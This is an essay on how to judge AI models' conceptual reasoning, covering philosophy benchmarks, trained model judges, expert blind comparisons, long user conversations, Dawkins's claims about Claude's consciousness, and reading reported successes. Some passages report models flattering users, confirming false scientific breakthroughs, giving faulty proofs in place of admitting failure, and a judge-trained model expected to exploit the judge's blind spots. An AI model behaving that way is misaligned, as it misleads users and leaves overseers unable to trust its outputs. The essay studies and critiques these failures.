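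GPT-4.1 Nano was one of the most consistent models, although its rankings of critiques had been no better than random in the 2025 paper. Consistency is necessary for all of a model's answers to be right, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them are. Training a model only for consistency might therefore leave its judgement just as poor.

Low consistency scores can also be less alarming than they look. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* tested 18 models on 493 sets of related logic questions, with an average of 3.9 questions per set. The best model, GPT-4.1, answered 83.0% of the questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7% of the sets. If its errors were independent, it would get every question right in about 49% of sets (0.83^3.9), which is close to the reported consistency score. The gap between the two scores is therefore limited evidence that contradiction is a separate weakness.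 The results do suggest that when the model got a question wrong, its answers to that set were seldom consistent with each other.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The team combines its tests into one number, the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA counts for 60%, ACCoRD for 20%, and a third test, DTBench, for 20%.

DTBench covers situations in which an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents, or a predictor of its behaviour, will do. In the best-known example, Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, since people who do so nearly always find the million. Causal decision theory recommends taking both,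 since your choice can't change what is already inside.

Philosophers agree about what each theory recommends here, even though they disagree about which theory is right. DTBench has 407 questions about what the theories recommend, which have definite answers, and 130 about a model's own attitudes, which don't count towards the index. According to Epoch AI, guessing would score 40% on the 407 questions. DTBench is a question-answering test on a philosophical subject, and it is nearly saturated, since Claude Fable 5 answered 98% correctly.

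For LMCA, the index uses a different score from the one in the 2025 paper. Epoch AI describes it as 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings. Adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change a correlation, so a model that rated every critique 0.2 too high would not lose points. Unlike the ranking error, the correlation also compares critiques of different positions, which may give a bigger advantage to a model that has learned what weak critiques usually look like.

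Experts don't agree perfectly with one another, so the team estimates that even an excellent judge would score only about 85 on LMCA. The highest realistic score on the whole index is therefore:

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6 (±2.1). Cooper and colleagues report that scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and loosely estimate that LMCA would begin to saturate in about a year. These scores predate GPT-6 Astra. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has since included LMCA in its preliminary tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that the model did better overall than public models in those tests, especially on tasks with clear measures and objective feedback, though LMCA gives the model no such feedback.

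Fable 5, Anthropic's best model on many other benchmarks, was not its best on the index. The index may measure something that other benchmarks miss. Another possible explanation is that Fable 5 refused some of the questions and the team used Opus 5's answers instead. Anthropic also collaborated on the index, which its own model leads, although the dataset and the raters belong mainly to Redwood Research, a separate AI safety organisation.

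The ceiling of 85 means that a model would lose marks for noticing a flaw that every rater had missed, so LMCA can't show that a model is a better judge than the people who rated the critiques. Cooper partly guarded against this by rechecking the cases where she and the strongest model judges disagreed most.

A good judge of arguments also doesn't necessarily produce good ones. Many people can recognise a strong objection they would never have thought of. The team can test production by asking one model to write a new critique and a second model to rate it. Before rating it, the second model is shown expert ratings of other critiques of the same position. The team says the resulting ratings are fairly accurate, but the index doesn't include this test yet. In the discussion of the daughter's boat, LMCA comes closest to testing whether a model can tell the good objection from the one about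 accountants. The model would still have to think of the distinction that answers the good objection.

### Training a judge

A model may also be able to judge arguments better than its first attempts suggest. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training Qwen 3.6-27B on the experts' ratings. The model had to give a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing any reasoning. Its rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability it gave to each. The training target was spread around the expert's rating, so that a near miss was penalized less than a large error.

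Training closed about half the gap between Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8 on critiques Qwen had not seen. Most of the improvement was on bad critiques. One test set contained 58 model-written critiques that the experts had rated 0.1 or lower. Before training, Qwen gave them an average of 0.72 and rated 29% of them 0.9 or higher. After training, it rated none that high. Before training, it had also overrated 42 equally bad critiques written by people, but it rated only 10% of those 0.9 or higher.

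The untrained model may have given high ratings to critiques because they were fluent and confident. Another explanation is that the dataset's makers used model judges to help select model-written critiques, and deliberately kept some that the judges overrated. The percentages are also based on few critiques, about 17 against 4.

The trained model kept its advantage on reworded critiques, which suggests that it had learned more than to distrust a certain style. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed at first, and the trained model did worse than the untrained one in two of the five trials. Longer training seemed to help. In one trial, it reduced the error on Mandarin critiques from 0.0980 to 0.0547, almost the same as on the English originals, although the model had trained on only 262 critiques.

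The model probably had most of the necessary ability already, since so few examples could hardly have taught it much philosophy. An untrained model's poor ratings are therefore weak evidence that it can't tell good arguments from bad. But the model learned to agree with these experts, and mainly with Cooper, including any blind spots she has. The researchers would like to use such judges to train models that argue better, but they expect that a model trained this way would learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead.

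### Law professors and contract questions

Experts can also compare models' work with people's without knowing which is which. The University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) describes a Stanford experiment on teaching contract law, a subject in which students have to weigh ambiguity and reach a defensible conclusion. Sixteen American law professors wrote 40 representative questions and short answers to them. They then made 2,918 comparisons between anonymous answers by professors and by models. They preferred the models' answers 75.33% of the time. They flagged 3.53% of the models' answers as harmful, compared with 12.06% of their colleagues' answers.

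If all 2,918 comparisons were independent, the standard error would be about 0.8 percentage points, but they came from only 16 people and 40 questions, so the result is less precise than that. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a preference this strong, and the professors' preferences were consistent with one another. The models did about as well as the best professors, so the 75% partly reflects how much the other professors' answers varied in quality.

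The experiment shows that models can write short explanations that experts prefer to ones written by their peers, in a field where judgement matters. But a short answer to a typical student's question is a fairly safe task, because both professors and models can rely on settled doctrine and familiar cases to explain, for example, when a contract is binding. The student in the experiment also never followed up with an awkward case.

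### Hypotheses from scientists' own papers

A much larger study asked scientists about ideas closer to their own work. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took preprints (papers posted before formal publication) and extracted the puzzle that each one addressed. They gave 26 models the puzzle and its background, but not the preprint's own hypotheses, and asked the models to propose hypotheses. The scientists who had written the preprints then rated five of these proposals for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

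The authors were unusually well placed to judge, but they rated only the models' hypotheses, so the study can't show whether they would have preferred these to a colleague's. Their willingness to pursue an idea also depended on more than its quality. They favoured ideas that resembled their own, and senior scientists were less willing to pursue the models' ideas even when they rated those ideas as highly as others did.

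The clearest difference between models and people was in negative hypotheses, which predict that something has no effect. Authors proposed these in only 0.8% of papers, but every model proposed them much less often. When the authors had proposed one, no model did in 90.6% of cases. A prediction of no effect can be the most interesting one when everybody expects an effect. The researchers suggest that models rarely make such predictions partly because scientists rarely publish null results, which leaves few in the training data.

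Bao and colleagues also tested models as judges of hypotheses. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any dimension. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the models rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Models also rated other models' hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. On a scale from 1 to 9, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the models' hypotheses 6.67 and the scientists' 4.36. The scientists' ratings don't support that preference.

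This resembles Qwen's overrating of bad critiques, and training helped here too. A small model trained on the scientists' preferences beat the best existing judges by up to 27%, and agreed with scientists more closely than independent reviewers agree with one another. The untrained judges, which included DeepSeek-R1 and a research version of o4-mini, are all old, so current models may be less prone to overrating. Until someone shows that they are, a model's favorable judgment of another model's idea is poor evidence that the idea is good.

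### Sixteen philosophy scholars over three years

*Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to philosophical discussion and one of the smallest. It followed 16 philosophy scholars and students from 2023 to 2025. Each year, the participants proposed questions they thought would best separate a person's answers from a model's. Eleven philosophy professors outside the group each answered one of the questions, and a model answered all of them. The participants then rated the anonymous answers from 1 to 5, using criteria they had drawn up together.

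| Year | Model | Model's average | Professors' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the model scored higher on all six criteria. Its lead was largest for coherence (4.7 to 4.0) and smallest for originality (3.8 to 3.6). The scores for philosophical depth were 4.1 to 3.7.

In interviews, meanwhile, the same participants became more sceptical. At first most of them dismissed the models. A year later many used them as assistants, and by 2025 they mostly denied that a model could think philosophically at all. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) quotes the published version of the study as saying that participants "sharpened the boundaries" around what they regarded as genuine philosophical thinking while recognising the models' formal competence.

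Meng and colleagues treat this as a paradox. They suggest that the rating criteria missed qualities that philosophers value, such as real puzzlement or the courage to question a premise. The participants may instead have raised their standards whenever a model met them.

The two sets of results may not conflict, because they concern different tasks. A model could write better short essays than professors and still argue badly when someone objects. One participant said that when he challenged a model's argument for free will by drawing an absurd conclusion from it, the model only returned to its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. In the blind test, the researchers started a new session for every question, so the model never had to defend an answer.

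The blind scores need some caution. The researchers report no statistical tests, and several participants dropped out or missed a year. Nine of the 16 were students when the study began, so many of them were rating answers by people who knew far more than they did. Participants received only 40 yuan a year, which may not have been enough for a professor to put much effort into an essay. The models were also well behind today's. Even so, an improvement of 1.5 points in two years is large, and the raters had no obvious wish to see the models improve.

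Removing the names from the answers may not have hidden who wrote them. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), reviewers judged whether research proposals came from a person or a model. Human reviewers identified the AI-written ones 72% to 84% of the time, depending on the model. The best AI reviewers classified all 32 proposals correctly. If the philosophy scholars could also recognise a model's prose, their scepticism would probably have lowered its scores, so the true gap in 2025 may have been wider. The law professors' attitudes to AI could have influenced their choices in either direction.

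### The AI Philosophy Competition

Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell are running a more demanding test, the first AI Philosophy Competition, for original essays that are mainly the work of AI. It aims to gauge these abilities "in a way transparent to the philosophical community" (quoted in Weinberg, 2026, *A Request from an AI*). The judges include well-known philosophers such as David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

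The rules allow some human guidance, and they allow autonomous AI agents to enter if a person acts as custodian and handles the correspondence. One agent, which calls itself Clips, wrote to Weinberg because it was having trouble with this requirement.

Specialist judges and a free choice of subject should make the competition a better test of original philosophy than rating critiques or answering students' questions. But it has no human-written essays for comparison, and a winning essay won't show how often a model can write one that good. An entrant could generate hundreds of essays and submit the best three, so some of the philosophical judgement might be the entrant's. Every entrant must also report how they produced their essays, so the judges will have some basis for working out who chose which ones to submit.

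## First-hand reports of long conversations with models

Most evidence about sustained conceptual dialogue comes from people describing their own long conversations with models. Their accounts resemble medical case reports, in which a doctor describes a single patient. A case report can show that something happens, such as a previously unnoticed side effect, but it can't show how often, partly because doctors rarely write up ordinary patients.

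A little arithmetic shows how weak one good conversation is as evidence of reliability. If a model draws an excellent distinction with probability p in each conversation, the chance that it does so in all of n conversations is pⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with n successes out of n:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

One successful conversation gives a lower bound of 5% on the model's success rate, at 95% confidence. Ten successes in a row raise the bound to about 74%. Even the 5% bound assumes that the person would have described the conversation however it went. If a thousand people talk to a model and only the most impressed one writes about it, the true rate could be much lower.

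### What a questioner can do

Conversations are worth taking seriously because a questioner can respond to what the model has just said. In the discussion of the daughter finishing her late father's boat, the questioner could ask why his ten years of work should count when a firm's 8 million does not. They could change the example so that he had paid a boatyard to do the work. If the model's amended definition gave the wrong answer for the new case, they could ask the model to fix it.

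They could also check whether the model's later answers were consistent with its earlier ones. The model had said that a government might reasonably finish a bridge so that contractors would keep trusting it. To be consistent, it should say the same of a firm that finishes a production line to keep its suppliers' trust. A fixed test can include such variations, but its author has to guess which ones will be relevant to each model's answers.

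The psychometrician John Rust (2026), in *When Intelligence Left the Test*, argues that fixed tests miss differences that appear only in conversation. He imagines two assistants that both score 82 out of 100 on a benchmark. An employee talks to each about claiming expenses for a dinner with a collaborator. One assistant asks about the employee's role and the amount, and explains that the claim needs an itemised receipt and may need prior approval. The other says the dinner should be fine, then that an expensive dinner is generally acceptable, and finally that the employee can submit the claim without an itemised receipt. None of its replies is a glaring mistake, but together they could get the employee into trouble.

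Rust invented the example, and the two employees in it ask different questions. The first asks what counts as "reasonable", while the second keeps pressing for permission. The careful assistant might also have given in under that pressure. The example shows how a conversation can expose a weakness, but a fair comparison of two models would need to apply the same pressure to both.

Rust takes his remedy from adaptive testing, which some admissions and licensing exams already use. In these tests, the computer chooses each question based on the answers so far, following rules the examiners wrote beforehand. For conversations with models, he wants a rule for choosing the next question, a rule for stopping, and a record of how each reply changed the assessment. He warns against prompting a model until you "get a feel" for it, because such impressions are hard to repeat and can easily be cherry-picked.

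Larson, in *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models*, reports that models often reopen questions that a conversation has already settled. People distinguish between asking whether something is true and asking what follows from it. When a biopsy has confirmed skin cancer and the patient wants to discuss treatment, the model may go back to asking whether there was really a diagnosis. That reply may be sensible caution on its own, so a single question could hardly reveal the fault. Larson does not count how often this happens, but his account is a reason to test for it.

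### Reports from mathematicians and philosophers

In 2025, Abram Demski, who works on AI safety, described using a model as an interactive textbook on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. His account appears in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with Tsvi about forecasts of AI progress. He double-checked the model's explanations and found no flaws. But when he asked it to apply the theory in a way that textbooks don't quite cover, it made basic mistakes. Demski compares this to students who have memorised the textbook and done none of the exercises.

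He had a similar experience when he asked models to prove new theorems. They typically produced a plausible argument with a basic error, usually a step that assumed what the proof was meant to establish. The errors remained in newer versions but were "harder to spot".

The model Demski questioned about category theory would have got full marks on a test of textbook questions. He found the weakness by asking one further question, and he knew enough to recognise the mistakes. But he doesn't name the model or say how many questions he tried, so nobody can repeat the conversation.

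Demski considers several explanations for these mistakes. Developers train models to do what people ask, so a model may produce something that looks like a proof when it should admit that it can't find one. It may also answer without working through the steps. Or it may be able to handle only cases close to its training data. A questioner could partly distinguish between these explanations by telling the model that "I can't prove this" is an acceptable answer, or by asking for the steps first. If the mistakes then disappeared, a basic inability to handle new cases would be a less likely cause.

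Demski had not tried the category-theory conversation with reasoning models, although he had seen that they still produced faulty proofs. Mathematicians' later reports are much more favourable. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a February challenge in which entrants had a week to get models to solve ten research-level questions. The mathematicians who chose the questions tried to avoid any likely to appear in training data. Models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help.

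In May, Tim Gowers reported in his blog post *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026) that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had produced a piece of PhD-level research in about an hour, with no serious mathematical input from him. According to The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research*, the model substantially improved a known bound in number theory, and a junior researcher involved called its key idea "completely original".

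These results make it hard to argue that the best models can't apply mathematics to new cases, but they are less informative about conversation. Gowers wanted a result, whereas Demski was asking questions to understand a subject. A model might be better at finding a proof than at identifying the misunderstanding behind a question.

Philosophers' early reports were mostly unfavourable. *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (Ye, Moore and colleagues, 2024) is based on the first author's interviews with 21 professional philosophers from 14 American departments, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes. Those with little or no experience of language models tried GPT-4 during the interview. None of the philosophers thought the models of the time could reliably help with the substantial part of their work, and they called the models "bland", "boring" and "cowardly".

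Several philosophers found it easy to talk a model into contradicting itself within one session. When they pointed out a problem, the model apologised effusively and offered a convincing-sounding correction that didn't fix it. Others complained that the models took no position on controversial questions and never asked a puzzled question of their own, which made the exchange feel like an interview. The philosophers wanted someone who would listen charitably but also push an idea forward and take intellectual risks.

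The interviews are now mainly of historical interest. Even at the time, they couldn't show whether the models were unable to defend a position or had learned to be polite and neutral. A philosopher could have tested this by asking a model to defend one view throughout the conversation and then raising objections. If the model still conceded every objection, training in neutrality would not fully explain its weakness.

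### Dawkins and Claude

In *When Dawkins met Claude*, the biologist Richard Dawkins (2026) draws on the Turing test and his conversations with Claude to argue that the longer and more searching an interrogation a machine passes, the more confident we should be that it is conscious. Claude had written him sonnets about the Forth Bridge, including one in the dialect of Robert Burns and one in the style of the comically bad poet William McGonagall. When he asked what it was like to be Claude, it replied that it didn't know whether it had an inner life, but that the conversation had felt "genuinely engaging".

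Slides from a Sorbonne course, *Two replies to Dawkins on AI consciousness*, set out Dawkins's argument in steps. Passing a sufficiently rich interrogation counts against denying that a machine is conscious, and Claude passes such an interrogation. Dawkins therefore asks what more could convince the doubters. He also asks what consciousness is for if a machine can do all this without it, since evolution could then apparently have produced equally capable animals that felt nothing.

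Most critics attack the first step. The Skeptic's *Richard Dawkins and AI* (2026) points out that a system trained to produce human-like text will describe human-like inner states whether or not it has any. Bayes' rule makes the objection precise:

odds after the conversation = odds before × P(words | conscious) ÷ P(words | not conscious)

If Claude would be about equally likely to say these things either way, the fraction is close to 1 and the conversation barely changes the odds. Talking for three more days would not help if every new sentence were also about equally likely either way.

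In *Richard Dawkins and The Claude Delusion*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus adds that Dawkins ignored how Claude produces its text and confused intelligence with consciousness. A chess computer is intelligent in some sense, but few people think it feels anything. Marcus also accuses Dawkins of arguing from personal incredulity, a mistake Dawkins criticised in people who couldn't believe animals evolved.

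The neuroscientist Anil Seth points out that hardly anyone suspects AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, of being conscious, even though it and language models both consist of algorithms trained on huge amounts of data. People may judge language models differently because they react to words. Seth also doubts that computation alone can produce consciousness, and compares a chatbot to a simulated hurricane, which can't blow the roof off a real house. Conversations with a chatbot can't settle whether he is right, because his claim is about what consciousness is.

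Julian Koplin and Megan Frances Moss, in ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026), emphasise that developers chose the persona Dawkins found so convincing and could have made the same model talk like a squirrel. Why Evolution Is True's *Richard Dawkins chats with AI about consciousness* (2025) discusses an earlier conversation in which ChatGPT told Dawkins that a future AI might be conscious. According to Ingram, in *Has Richard Dawkins lost his mind or has AI gained one?*, ChatGPT described its own emotional talk as a performance. Claude was more uncertain about itself. The contrast could reflect a real difference between the two systems, but different training would explain it just as well.

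Some of the criticism is weaker. In Why Evolution Is True's *Dawkins* (2026), the biologist Jerry Coyne says one of the differences between people and machines is that machines have no subjective sensations, which is the point in dispute. In The NESS's *Richard Dawkins Discovers AI and Philosophy* (2026), Steven Novella describes asking ChatGPT whether to walk or drive to a carwash 100 metres away. It recommended walking, but when he reworded the question it recommended driving, because otherwise the car wouldn't get there. Since a model's answers can vary between identical requests, he would have had to ask each version several times to show that the wording made the difference. Bad reasoning is also poor evidence about consciousness, since conscious people reason badly too.

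Novella is more persuasive on method. He thinks Dawkins looked for support for his own view instead of trying to refute it, and asked the wrong questions. People have written a great deal about consciousness and mortality, so a model can easily sound profound about them. A technical question about an unusual case would have been a harder test.

The mathematician Olle Häggström partly defends Dawkins in *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay*. He concedes that the Turing test isn't a test of consciousness, but notes that nobody can observe other people's consciousness either. Turing called it a "polite convention" to assume that everyone thinks. Critics reply that other people have brains like ours. Häggström answers that nobody knows which features of a brain matter for consciousness, its biology or the computations it performs. He finds Marcus's certainty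 less reasonable than Dawkins's doubts.

By November, Dawkins was more cautious. In *Dawkins’s leap of faith*, Hoskin asked him whether he still believed Claude was conscious. Dawkins said "I don't know" and added that he had perhaps been foolish to stick his neck out. He still wants people who expect future machines to be conscious to say what those machines could do that Claude doesn't already do. There may be no behavioural answer. If so, his critics are right to look at mechanisms, although they have no agreed theory of which mechanisms would be enough for consciousness.

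Conversation is better evidence of reasoning than of consciousness. A model that answers a new objection with a sound distinction has done what the questioner wanted to test, while a model can write that it feels engaged without feeling anything. But Dawkins's conversations are weak evidence about reasoning because of how he conducted and judged them.

### How a conversation can mislead

The person asking the questions may supply the ideas. The Church Times quotes Dawkins's account of how he proposed the name "Claudia" for his conversation with Claude, and how the two of them sadly agreed that she would die when he deleted the file. At least the name came from Dawkins, though the idea that a conversation can have a name and a death may seem like Claude's insight into its own situation. This often happens in conceptual discussions, because a person who describes a clever counterexample has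 usually already seen the distinction it calls for, and the model may only have to put it into words. This is a much smaller concern in Gowers's case, because he contributed no mathematics.

A model may also reflect the user's own views. A reader of Larson's essay posted a conversation about a prayer he says nearly every day. The model praised the prayer's structure, related it to the ideals of science they had discussed, and told him that he rarely asks questions just to collect facts. Its response is articulate, but much of it restates his own interests and the wording of his prayer. The model also wrote that the last line "changes everything". He could have tested this by giving a fresh session the prayer without that line, or with the lines in a different order, and saying that a stranger had written it. If the model admired that version just as much, its praise would be weak evidence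 of the prayer's quality.

Fluent writing makes weak ideas look better than they are. In a reply to readers, eggsyntax, who wrote *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), says that some scientific papers people write with models add together quantities with different units, such as a level of "meaningness" and the number of seconds since the Big Bang. A physics student would reject that sum in a rough calculation, but it is easier to miss in a confidently written ten-page paper full of equations. Untrained model judges similarly overrated bad philosophical critiques.

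Finally, the person judging a conversation has often been persuaded by it. According to *Is AI already conscious?*, a *Daily Mail* report (Hunter, 2026), Claude told Dawkins that he had asked possibly the most precisely formulated question anyone had ever asked about its existence. Dawkins wondered whether a being capable of such a thought could be unconscious. He was also the only judge of how well Claude had understood his unpublished novel. Authors know best what their novels mean, but they are poorly placed to discount a reader's admiration.

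### Discoveries that were not real

Those four problems can occur together when someone spends weeks developing a scientific theory with a model. eggsyntax's 2025 post on the forum LessWrong is for people who believe they have made a breakthrough this way. The post's warning signs include a conversation of more than eight turns in which the model confirms the breakthrough, a user who has never published in the field, and words such as "quantum", "recursive" and "coherence". Some models tell users that their own doubts show the theory is right.

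The post's first check is to decide how much weight to give a different model's opinion, then describe the theory to that model with no memory of earlier conversations. The suggested prompt asks for a critical analysis without saying who wrote the theory, because models often validate work that users present as their own. It also asks the model to consider several hypotheses and give each a probability. The post advises against taking a critical answer back to the first model, which may well explain the criticism away.

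Suppose that 10 of 1,000 such theories are sound, and that a fresh model approves 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. It will approve 9 sound theories and 198 unsound ones, so only about 4% of the theories it approves are sound. Of the 793 it rejects, only one is sound. On these assumptions, a rejection is a good reason to stop, but an approval only justifies going on to a harder test.

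For the harder test in the post, the user states a specific hypothesis, records its predictions in advance, and runs an experiment that could prove it wrong. Charlie Steiner, a reader of the post, objects that much good science doesn't follow this pattern, since scientists also make observations and find better explanations for known results. Another reader recommends asking a model to search for earlier work on the idea, because models are quick to agree that something is novel. eggsyntax agrees with much of this but worries that people who have been misled would use any exception as an excuse. There is often no experiment to run for a philosophical idea, so more depends on the fresh session and on other people's judgement.

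One reader reports that he came across the post while developing such a theory, recognised his project in the warning signs and felt "crushed and humiliated". He half-convinced himself that the post didn't apply to him because the model had only helped to organise his reasoning, and he carried on with a constant feeling of dread. The experts he wrote to never replied, and he eventually decided to submit the work for peer review. He may have been right that the ideas were his, but he was relying on his memory of a long collaboration. An outside reader with the full transcript could have checked.

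### A procedure for conversations that count

A questioner could avoid many of these problems by writing down the topic, the main cases, a stopping rule, and the replies that would count as success or failure before the conversation begins. Otherwise, the questioner can easily decide afterwards that the conversation was meant to test whatever the model did well. The philosophers Ye and colleagues interviewed would find this restrictive, since they valued discussions with no preset agenda. But the questioner can still explore freely after the planned part and report that exploration separately.

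The plan should include some deliberate errors, such as a bad argument or a false account of something the model said earlier. It also needs good objections, so that a model can't pass by rejecting everything. The questioner should word both the same way, without praise or hints about their own view.

Even neutrally worded questions may lead the model, because the choice of examples can favour one side. The questioner should start a fresh session and argue for the opposing view. If the model agrees both times, it has probably followed the questioner. The questioner should then publish both transcripts in full, along with any abandoned sessions.

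Outside readers who don't know the predictions or which speaker is the model can then mark who introduced each idea. Readers can often recognise a model's prose, so someone may first have to rewrite both speakers' turns in a plain style. A second person should check that the rewriting hasn't improved the arguments.

### A short conversation about coincidence

Suppose a philosopher wants to test whether a model can repair a definition of "coincidence". She plans six messages and predicts that the model will amend its definition when a case refutes it, reject two planted errors, and judge a final case in line with its own definition.

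The model first defines a coincidence as two events that happen together although neither caused the other. The user then describes two neighbours who leave home with umbrellas on the same morning. The model replies that they probably heard the same forecast, so this is not a coincidence, and adds to its definition that the events must not share a cause.

She then describes two sisters who run into each other at Lisbon airport, one on her way to a wedding and the other to a job interview. Neither could have made the trip without the invention of the aeroplane, so the events share a cause, and the new definition implies that the meeting was no coincidence. The model answers that a shared cause matters only if it explains why the events happened together. The invention of the aeroplane explains how each sister could get to Lisbon, but not why both were there that day.

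Next, she introduces the first planted error, arguing that things "coincide" when they occupy the same place, so events in different cities can't be a coincidence. The model replies that the word has a wider meaning, and gives the example of twins in different cities who break the same arm on the same day. She then falsely tells the model that its first definition required coincidences to be surprising. The model apologises for dropping the requirement and puts it back.

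In the final case, two strangers on a train have the same novel in their bags, and nobody ever finds out. The model calls this a coincidence, which contradicts the definition it had just accepted, because that definition requires someone to be surprised.

In the fresh session, she argues that a coincidence is any match that people find surprising. The model objects that when a magician correctly predicts which card someone will pick, the match is surprising but not a coincidence, because the magician arranged it.

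Three outside readers then mark who deserves credit for each of the main ideas.

| Idea | Who stated it first | Readers who credit the model |
|---|---|---|
| Events with a shared cause are not a coincidence | Model | 1 of 3 |
| Almost any two events share some distant cause | Philosopher | 0 of 3 |
| The shared cause must explain why the events happened together | Model | 3 of 3 |
| Coincidences must be surprising | Philosopher (planted) | 0 of 3 |
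| The conjuror's prediction is surprising but not a coincidence | Model | 3 of 3 |

The model stated the first idea, but two of the readers credit it to the philosopher because the umbrella example pointed so clearly to the answer. One reader recognises the distinction about shared causes from a book. The model may therefore have learned the distinction in training, but it still had to identify it as an answer to the objection about aeroplanes.

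The first prediction succeeded, the second partly succeeded, and the third failed. The model found a distinction that met a good objection, and a counterexample to a view the philosopher was defending. But it accepted a false account of its own words and then failed to apply the definition that resulted. If she had written about the conversation afterwards without making predictions first, she might well have described the reply about the aeroplane and forgotten the strangers on the train. To find out how often each of these results occurs, she could repeat the sessions ten times and have someone else ask the questions in some of them.

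## What capability reports license

A capability report is any published claim about what a model can do, whether it comes from a laboratory or from one user describing a conversation. People who agree on the facts often disagree about what follows from them. They may accept that a model proved a theorem but dispute whether it can do research, whether it will soon do more, and whether anyone should trust it where nobody can check its answers. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, as does each step in Kane's chain of inferences.

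### From one success to an ability

In February 2025, the AI theorist Cole Wyeth wrote that language models had "never done anything important". He argued that they had proved no theorem anyone cared about and produced no new insight in any science. Demski quoted the claim and asked whether anyone could name a model's insight that had helped a real project and wasn't available anywhere else.

Wyeth's argument depends on how much of the scientific literature models can recall. We would expect a person who remembered that much to notice some connection that specialists had missed. If models never did, they probably lacked something people have.

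One clear insight would have refuted the claim, but Demski's readers struggled to find one. Demski had heard of a chemist who couldn't get a step in a synthesis to work. A model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change that fixed it. The chemist assumed the idea came from the internet, but searched for it and found nothing. The story is second-hand, and a failed search doesn't show that the idea was missing from the training data.

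The other candidates had different weaknesses. Google's AI co-scientist proposed five hypotheses, one of which a research team had already confirmed but not published. A reader later found that the team had published a related result and given it to the system. DeepMind's FunSearch found a record-sized cap set (a collection of points, here in eight dimensions, with no three in a line), but only after a model had written millions of programs, nearly all of which failed. In a mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez, models suggested a conjecture, which the three researchers proved. Models then found a more elegant proof, but the researchers picked it out of many bad ones.

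Wyeth said he would accept a proof of any open conjecture, as long as nobody had constructed the conjecture for the purpose. He thought mathematics would give the clearest cases, because people can verify a proof objectively without running an experiment. In biology or chemistry, he couldn't tell whether a model had proposed hundreds of ideas and failed with most of them.

One reader questioned the demand that a model do everything alone. Mathematicians often think of five half-formed ideas and reject four. The reader argued that if a model supplies the ideas and a person decides which to reject, they share the insight. People who give the person all the credit until the model can do both jobs will mistake steady progress for a sudden leap.

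RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) predicted that such disputes would drag on, because "novel" and "useful" are partly matters of taste, and credit is hard to assign afterwards. It suggested that the most convincing discovery would be a new concept that people could understand and build on.

The unit distance proof of May 2026 meets Wyeth's standard. Erdős made the conjecture eighty years ago, so it wasn't constructed for a language model. The proof also comes close to RAND's standard, since mathematicians used its ideas within weeks. Wyeth's claim may have been true in February 2025, when none of the counterexamples was convincing, but it no longer is.

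People still disagree about how much insight models have. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis calls the results so far of training on mathematics "conceptually stale". In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 papers on open problems, and Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that they contain "clever new ideas" that mathematicians could put to new uses once they understood them. Whether mathematicians go on to use the ideas this way will be better evidence than either writer's impression.

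### Attempts, elicitation and the human share

Even a brilliant proof shows only that a model succeeded once. When people say a model has an ability, they usually mean that it would succeed fairly often on similar problems, and judging that requires knowing how many times it failed.

Suppose a company announces that its model has settled ten open conjectures. The model may have made 12 attempts, each at a different conjecture, or it may have made 5,000.

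| | 12 attempts | 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 83% | 0.2% |
| 95% confidence interval | 52% to 98% | 0.1% to 0.4% |
| Cost per success, at $2,000 an attempt | $2,400 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected false successes, if every answer is bad and a judge approves 1 bad answer in 500 | 0.02 | 10 |

If a proof checker has verified the ten proofs, they are equally good in both versions. But a mathematician with an eleventh conjecture should expect only the first model to solve it.

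Without a checker, the number of attempts affects how confident we can be that any reported success is real. A judge who wrongly approves one bad answer in 500 would approve about ten of 5,000 answers from a model with no ability, but would rarely approve any if there were only 12.

The company should also report the number of problems separately from the number of tries at each one. A model that needed 500 tries at each of ten conjectures would also have made 5,000 tries, but it would have solved every problem it was given. With a checker and enough money, that model could be very useful.

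*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the 372 results in OpenAI's October release came from about 4,000 problems, a rate of 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, so it fully solved about 6% of the problems. Computing cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failures cost as much as the successes, including them makes the cost per result about eleven times higher, though still small beside a mathematician's salary.

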